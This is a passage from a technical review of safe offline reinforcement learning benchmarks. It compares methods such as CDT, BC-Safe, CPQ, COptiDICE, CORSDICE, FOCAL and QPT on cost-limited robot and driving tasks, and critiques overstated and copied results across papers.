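In Bullet-Safety-Gym, CDT was safe on five of the eight tasks, the same five on which the earlier CDT paper had tested it. It was unsafe on the other three, with costs of 1.16, 1.07 and 1.78. The five tasks may be easier, or the match may be chance. The same pattern would also be likely if CDT's developers had refined it until it worked on those five tasks.

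In Safety-Gymnasium, CDT was safe on all five speed-limit tasks and unsafe on all eight Goal and Button tasks, where its costs ran from 1.12 to 1.68. Liu and colleagues attribute its difficulties to randomness in the tasks. The "lucky" starts described earlier would particularly hurt CDT, because it is given targets of high reward and low cost. BC-Safe trains on the same lucky recordings, but it imitates all the safe trajectories, including the slow and careful ones, and was safe on seven of the eight Goal and Button tasks. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the Push tasks also start from random layouts and CDT was safe on three of those four.

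Liu and colleagues also overstate BC-Safe's results in the preprint's appendix. They write that its cost stays below 1 "across all tasks", but the accompanying table has seven exceptions. The largest is 3.38 on Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle2. The dataset for that task has only 940 trajectories, with costs as high as 400, so a limit of 20 probably leaves BC-Safe little to imitate. The next largest is 3.25, on MetaDrive's hard roads with sparse traffic. BC-Safe's cost was never above 0.40 on the other eight driving tasks, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the exception in either version of the paper.

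### The authors' explanation: errors in predicted cost

Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ to their cost critics. As described earlier, the policy takes too much risk when the critic underestimates cost and becomes too conservative when the critic overestimates it.

CPQ's results fit this well. It produced costs of 12.51 on one task and 0.03 on another, which is hard to explain by a general tendency toward either risk or caution. CPQ also deliberately raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, so overestimated costs are an obvious possible explanation for its results in MetaDrive.

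However, the scores do not isolate the cause. The direct test would compare each critic's prediction with the cost its policy incurs in the simulator, but neither version of the paper reports this comparison. A very high cost does not prove that a critic was at fault, either. BC-All has no critic, yet its score of 13.1 on HalfCheetahVelocity also implies a cost above that of any recorded episode.

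The two other methods without a conventional cost critic also had unsafe results, CDT on 17 tasks and COptiDICE on 30. COptiDICE does estimate cost, by reweighting the recorded costs, and errors in that estimate could cause similar failures. Bad cost predictions are a plausible cause of many of the failures, but there must be others, such as lucky recordings and imitation errors that lead a policy into situations its data do not cover.

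### Circle tasks in two simulators

Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have tasks in which a robot earns reward for driving in a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a safe zone. The tasks are defined almost identically, but Liu and colleagues observe that many methods failed in Safety-Gymnasium and could stay safe in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps make training harder.

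The contrast between the simulators is real but smaller than this description implies. Each simulator has 28 combinations of seven methods and four circle tasks. Four of these kept to the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium and nine did in Bullet-Safety-Gym. All 13 came from BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ.

The car appears in both simulators and allows a closer comparison:

| Method | Normalized cost, Bullet-Safety-Gym CarCircle | Normalized cost, Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle1 |
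|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| CDT | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 2.29 |

Episodes last up to 300 steps in the first task and 500 in the second, which fits the paper's explanation. But the limits also differ in how strict they are relative to the data. Recorded costs reach 100 in the first task, 2.5 times its loosest limit, and 250 in the second, about 3.1 times its loosest limit. The experiments did not vary episode length alone, so the explanation remains a guess. A good score on a task in one simulator may not carry over to nearly the same task in another.

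### Less data, false labels and missing trajectories

The team also retrained the methods on altered datasets from the two robot simulators, but not from MetaDrive. It charts the average results for each simulator, so the charts show general tendencies but not how individual tasks responded.

In one test, the researchers kept only part of each dataset. Most methods incurred less cost when they had more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT still performed well with little.

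In another test, the team falsely relabeled 1, 5 or 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories as having high reward and a cost below the limit, which imitates lucky episodes or faulty records. Several methods performed much worse, and CPQ in Safety-Gymnasium lost a lot of reward and incurred more cost. The preprint's first chart of this test contained an error, and its appendix has a corrected version.

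Unlike BC-Safe, CDT has some protection against such outliers. According to the CDT paper, its code filters out trajectories with abnormal combinations of reward and cost before training. CDT also bases its invented examples on several trajectories near the best safe one, rather than on that one alone.

The third test removed trajectories selectively. To make a "tempting" dataset, the researchers deleted episodes with costs in the lower half of the cost range and rewards in the upper half. The remaining episodes with the highest rewards also had high costs, and in Bullet-Safety-Gym the trained policies generally had high rewards and high costs. To make a "low-reward" dataset, the researchers instead deleted high-reward episodes from the upper half of the cost range, and the policies' costs tended to fall.

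The CDT paper has a way of measuring this temptation and some numbers to go with it. For a limit κ, Liu and colleagues define

ε = (highest reward among trajectories with cost ≤ κ) − (highest reward among trajectories with cost ≥ κ)

A method that only maximizes reward will probably break the limit when ε is negative, because the highest-reward trajectory in the data is over the limit. Such a method may be enough when ε is positive, because that trajectory is then safe. The team tested this on AntRun and DroneRun by deleting the over-limit trajectories with higher rewards than trajectories right at the limit, which made ε positive on both tasks, and then training three methods that ignore cost.

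| Method | Full data: reward / cost | After deletion: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.73 / 3.58 | 0.73 / 0.97 |
| BCQ | 0.79 / 4.20 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| BEAR | 0.67 / 1.08 | 0.59 / 0.28 |

All three averages fell below 1 without any change to the algorithms. But each average covers only two tasks, and two of the six individual results still exceeded the limit: BCQ at 1.19 on AntRun and the Decision Transformer at 1.03 on DroneRun. Liu and colleagues also caution that ε is a poor guide when starts are random, because one lucky trajectory with a high reward and no cost can make a dangerous dataset look easy.

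## Re-tests, explanations and repairs, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026, Haroon and Fleming published results from retraining five of the benchmark's seven methods on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They set one cost limit per task, 20 on the five speed-limit tasks and 25 on the ten Goal, Button and Circle tasks, so that averaging over several limits could not hide a violation. BC-Safe kept to the limit on 12 tasks, CDT on five, CPQ on four, and COptiDICE and BC-All on two each. The methods ranked in much the same order as in 2024.

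CPQ's results were again extreme. Its reward collapsed on three of the four tasks where it was safe, while its cost averaged 390 and 460 per episode on the car's two Button tasks. As in 2024, its cost on CarButton2, the harder of the two, exceeded that of the highest-cost episode in its training data.

COptiDICE stayed within the cost limit on HalfCheetah and CarGoal1. BC-All, which imitates the data without taking cost into account, also stayed within the limit on CarGoal1, so HalfCheetah is the only task where COptiDICE met the limit and BC-All did not.

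### The same method with different costs

BC-All ignores the cost limit, so its raw cost should be about the same whenever someone trains it on the same data. The published scores allow a rough check of this. In Safety-Gymnasium, dividing BC-All's normalized cost by 0.0292 gives its raw cost, as described earlier. The table lists the raw costs calculated this way from the 2024 scores and from scores that Kim and colleagues published in June 2025, assuming they used the same three limits.

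| Task | Implied by the 2024 scores | Implied by the 2025 scores | Measured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| PointGoal2 | 68 | 69 | 77 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 449 | 88 | 106 |

None of the papers makes this comparison, and the 2026 figures come from a single training run. The figures for most navigation tasks agree about as well as those in the first two rows, but the figures for the speed-limit tasks differ more. On HalfCheetah, the 2024 cost is more than four times either later figure. The papers don't explain the gap, but it is a reason to put less weight on the 2024 costs for speed-limit tasks.

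### Asking CDT for a lower cost

CDT lets users change the cost limit after training, which should make it easy to correct a policy that exceeds the limit. To test this, Haroon and Fleming trained CDT on the full data and ran it with cost targets from the actual limit down to 5.

On the speed-limit and Circle tasks, lowering the cost target reduced CDT's cost. On the Swimmer task, for example, its cost fell from 21.5 to 6.9 as the target dropped from 20 to 5. Choosing the safest target for each task raised the number of safe tasks from five to seven.

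On the eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the cost limit at every target. Its cost on CarGoal1 was 37.8 with a target of 25 and 40.9 with a target of 5. On PointButton1, its cost stayed near 100 whatever the target.

Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that CDT tries to follow a trade-off between reward and cost that these datasets do not contain. The datasets do contain low-cost driving, since BC-Safe learned from them to drive at a cost of 9 on CarGoal1. But they probably lack driving that combines low cost with high reward, except in the "lucky" episodes described earlier.

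### Training CDT on safer data

Haroon and Fleming's own method changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. It trains a network on pairs of short clips to predict which is safer, then ranks trajectories by the network's average score over an episode. It then draws 200 trajectories at random and checks only whether each one broke the cost limit.

The procedure uses these 200 answers to test whether at most 25 percent of a selection is unsafe. It starts with the top 15 percent of the ranking and moves on to larger selections as long as the test succeeds. The chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25 percent unsafe is at most 10 percent. If the first selection fails, the procedure issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

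Behavior cloning on the selected data kept to the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks. BC-Safe did equally well, but it requires every trajectory to be labeled as within or over the limit. All safety judgments in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function, so the method has not been tested on human judgments, which can contain errors.

Only four tasks received a certificate. The researchers retrained CDT on three certified selections per task, with three seeds per selection, and its cost stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. CDT had already met the limit on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with the full data, so the improvement came on the other two tasks, both Goal tasks. The table gives raw reward and cost per episode, with a cost limit of 25.

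| Task | CDT, full data | CDT, certified data | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.1 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 10.1 / 9.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.2 / 36.8 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 10.4 / 12.6 |

CDT became safe when trained on the certified data, but its reward fell by more than 70 percent, to below that of BC-Safe. CDT's synthetic training examples require data with a full range of costs, so the researchers had to leave them out when using the certified data. Leaving them out with the full data still gave costs of 52 and 47, so the safety improvement came from the certified data.

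The researchers also tried a looser standard that allowed up to 40 percent unsafe trajectories, and eight tasks received certificates. Cloning was safe on 22 of the 24 selections they tested, and CDT on 14. Haroon and Fleming argue that cloning follows the majority of its examples, while CDT targets high reward and so learns from the unsafe minority that obtained it.

### Whole trajectories or separate pieces

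Xu and colleagues hoped that a good learner would stitch together safe pieces of safe and unsafe drives. Haroon and Fleming tested a crude version of this idea by cloning all the safe segments in the data instead of whole safe trajectories. The resulting policies kept to the cost limit on only two of the 15 tasks.

They illustrate the difficulty with a corridor in which an agent chooses a safe or a risky action at every step. Suppose 20 percent of the recordings come from an expert who always chooses the safe action, and the rest come from a driver who chooses it 70 percent of the time. At any given step, the share of safe actions in the data is

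0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

A clone's action depends only on its current position, so it takes the safe action with probability 0.76 at each step. It gets through a ten-step corridor without a risky action in 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 percent, of its runs. The share among the recordings is higher, about 22 percent, because some drivers are careful all the way through, a pattern the clone doesn't capture. Training only on those recordings solves this completely, because every example then shows the safe action.

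The benchmark's robots are less extreme cases because their position and speed partly show how they have been driving. On PointGoal1, for example, Haroon and Fleming met the cost limit by giving heavy weight to individual steps that looked safe, but they found no weighting that met it on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2.

Selecting whole trajectories does not always keep cost within the limit either. BC-Safe trained only on trajectories within the limit, but its average cost was 37 on Swimmer, 33 on PointButton2 and 44 on PointCircle2. The Swimmer results varied widely between seeds.

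### Why COptiDICE fails, and a repair

COptiDICE reweights the recorded actions and has no conventional cost critic, so its failures need a separate explanation. Kim and colleagues describe two weaknesses in its design.

One is a biased estimate in COptiDICE's training objective. The objective applies a convex function, one that curves upward like a square, to an average over possible next states. The data contain only one next state for each recorded step, so the algorithm applies the function to each outcome and then averages, which gives a different answer. For example, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, and its square is 0, but the average of their squares is 1. The bias arises whenever the same action can lead to different next states.

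The other weakness, mentioned earlier, is that COptiDICE can give zero weight to every recorded action in a state. Kim and colleagues argue that this gets worse as the number of possible states grows.

Researchers working on offline learning without cost limits had already found that semi-gradient updates, which treat the predicted value of the next state as a fixed target, earned more reward. Kim and colleagues' version adds a separate network that learns the average over next states, which removes the bias. Every state keeps at least one action with a positive weight, so the gaps disappear too.

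But the modification changes the meaning of the weights. They now compare only the choice of action within a state:

w(a|s) = π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)

Here π is the new policy and π_D is the policy that collected the data. The weights no longer show how often the new policy visits each state, which is needed to estimate its total cost.

Suppose 10 percent of the recorded steps are in a crowded lane where every action costs 1, and the other steps cost nothing. A new policy that spends 80 percent of its time in that lane averages a cost of 0.8 per step. The estimate from the new weights is still 0.1, because it is calculated as if the policy visited the lane as often as the old drivers did. Kim and colleagues found that simply adding a cost limit to the modified method failed completely.

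Their repair, CORSDICE, computes the missing part separately. It first finds the action weights w(a|s) for a reward with a price on cost, r − λc. It then looks for state weights w(s) under which visits to each state match the arrivals from other states and from the start. The product of the two gives the cost estimate:

estimated cost = average over the data of w(s)·w(a|s)·c(s, a)

The algorithm uses this estimate to adjust λ and then repeats the process.

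Kim and colleagues tested the estimates on three simulated walking robots, using reward instead of cost. With the action weights alone, the typical error in the predicted return was 91 on Hopper, 88 on HalfCheetah and 112 on Walker2d. Adding the state weights reduced these errors to 21, 26 and 9.

CORSDICE was safe on all 38 benchmark tasks, BC-Safe on 30 and COptiDICE on 12. CORSDICE also earned a higher average reward than BC-Safe in each simulator, with the largest gap in MetaDrive (0.62 to 0.45). Its only nearly idle policy was on Safety-Gymnasium's easier car-circle task, where its reward was −0.05.

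None of CORSDICE's 38 normalized costs exceeded 1, and ten were between 0.9 and 1. A very accurate cost estimate could produce this pattern, but so could choosing the settings by running policies in the simulator. The result is impressive, but it does not show how much each change contributed.

### Aiming for no violations at all

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues introduced FISOR, which is designed to avoid every violation instead of keeping the average cost under a limit. It classes a state as feasible if some policy could avoid all future violations from there, and as infeasible otherwise. In feasible states, the policy is trained to seek reward while staying safe, and in infeasible states, to keep the coming violation as small as possible.

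FOCAL, a method from November 2026, uses the same division. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe how it learns which states are feasible. Each state gets a score h(s) of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has one. A network then estimates

V(s) = the lowest value any policy can achieve for the highest h on the path from s

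and the method treats the state as feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. When it runs, FOCAL generates 16 possible actions. A hazard critic, which predicts the worst future violation after an action, removes those it considers unsafe, and FOCAL takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the least hazardous one. FISOR generates actions with a slower diffusion model and needed about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps on one task, compared with 1.4 seconds for FOCAL.

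Neither FOCAL nor FISOR uses the cost limit κ in its training objective. The benchmark still scores them on average cost, and Keswani and colleagues used strict limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. Both methods were safe on all 26 tasks tested, but neither achieved zero violations in practice. In MetaDrive, FOCAL's average cost was 0.70 times the limit, or about 3.5 per episode.

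CPQ was safe on 12 of the 26 tasks, CDT on 10, COptiDICE on 2 and BC-All on none. All 12 of CPQ's safe policies had a reward of zero or less. Keswani and colleagues did not include BC-Safe, so their results do not show whether FOCAL beats the simple method that did best in 2024.

The FOCAL team tested the accuracy of its hazard critic directly, which the 2023 team had not reported doing. On three Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, they looked at steps that came before a violation in the same episode. The critic had classified the action as safe at 13 to 26 percent of these steps. Some of those errors may be due to the policy's later actions rather than the prediction. FOCAL still stayed within the limit on all three tasks, so a method can meet the benchmark's standard even when its critic makes many mistakes.

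### Combining CDT with critics

In September 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced QPT, which adds reward and cost critics to a sequence model like CDT. Its training minimizes

imitation error − α₁·(predicted reward) + α₂·(predicted cost)

where α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each prediction. When QPT runs, it proposes actions for several pairs of reward and cost targets. It rejects those whose predicted cost is above the cost target and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. This also spares the user from having to find a good pair of targets by trial and error.

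With a cost limit of 10 on every task, QPT was safe on all 38 tasks, BC-Safe on 37, FISOR on 33, CPQ on 27, CDT on 23 and COptiDICE on 14. But some of the safe policies earned very little reward. QPT and BC-Safe were each safe with a reward of at least 0.05 on 35 tasks. QPT's lead over BC-Safe was largest in MetaDrive, where its average reward was 0.71, compared with 0.36 for BC-Safe. In the other two simulators it led by only 0.06 and 0.04.

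For each method and task, Hu and colleagues reported results for the configuration with the highest reward among those that were safe, or the one with the lowest cost if none was. This selection makes every method look safer than it would to a user who has to choose a configuration without the simulator. It may be one reason CPQ was safe on more tasks here than in 2024, even though the limit was stricter.

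### Identical scores in separate papers

Many of the baseline scores in these papers do not seem to come from new experiments. Kim and colleagues also tested a diffusion-model version of CORSDICE under a stricter limit, and they say they took that test's CDT and FISOR scores from the FISOR paper. Keswani and colleagues say they used the OSRL code for CDT, but CDT's reward and cost match to two decimal places on all 24 tasks that the two papers share.

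Hu and colleagues also write that they ran the baselines themselves, but on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks their scores for CPQ, COptiDICE, BCQ-Lag and FISOR are identical to those of Keswani and colleagues. Separate training runs would almost never match exactly, so both teams probably copied these scores from the same source, most likely the FISOR paper.

Hu and colleagues' costs for CPQ on CarButton2 (12.51) and BC-Safe on Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle2 (3.38) also match the 2024 benchmark. The 2024 figures are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, while Hu and colleagues use a limit of 10. If they copied these figures, the costs are on the wrong scale for that limit. The many failures of CPQ and COptiDICE across these papers are therefore not all independent evidence. Haroon and Fleming's retraining is a better check because they report the raw costs of their own runs.

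The table shows how many tasks each method kept safe. A dash means the paper does not list the method for that comparison.

| Comparison | Tasks | Cost limits | BC-Safe | CDT | CPQ | COptiDICE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 benchmark | 38 | Average over 20, 40, 80 or 10, 20, 40 | 31 | 21 | 20 | 8 | – |
| CORSDICE, 2025 | 38 | Apparently as in 2024 | 30 | – | – | 12 | 38 |
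| Certified selection, 2026 | 15 | 20 or 25 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| QPT, 2026 | 38 | 10 | 37 | 23 | 27 | 14 | 38 |
| FOCAL, 2026 | 26 | 10 or 5 | – | 10 | 12 | 2 | 26 |

The counts in different rows are not comparable because the limits and tasks differ. A Safety-Gymnasium policy with a constant cost of 15 would have a normalized cost of 0.44 under the 2024 rule and 1.5 with a limit of 10, so it would count as safe in the first row and unsafe in the last two.

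Even under similar limits, results for cloning safe trajectories differ between papers. In their stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model to imitate only the safe trajectories, and it was safe on 16 of 26 tasks, including three of the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Hu and colleagues report that BC-Safe was safe on all nine. On CarButton1, the normalized cost was 5.25 for the diffusion model and 0.51 for BC-Safe. The gap might be partly due to the different networks, or to Hu and colleagues reporting only the best configuration, but neither group tested these explanations.
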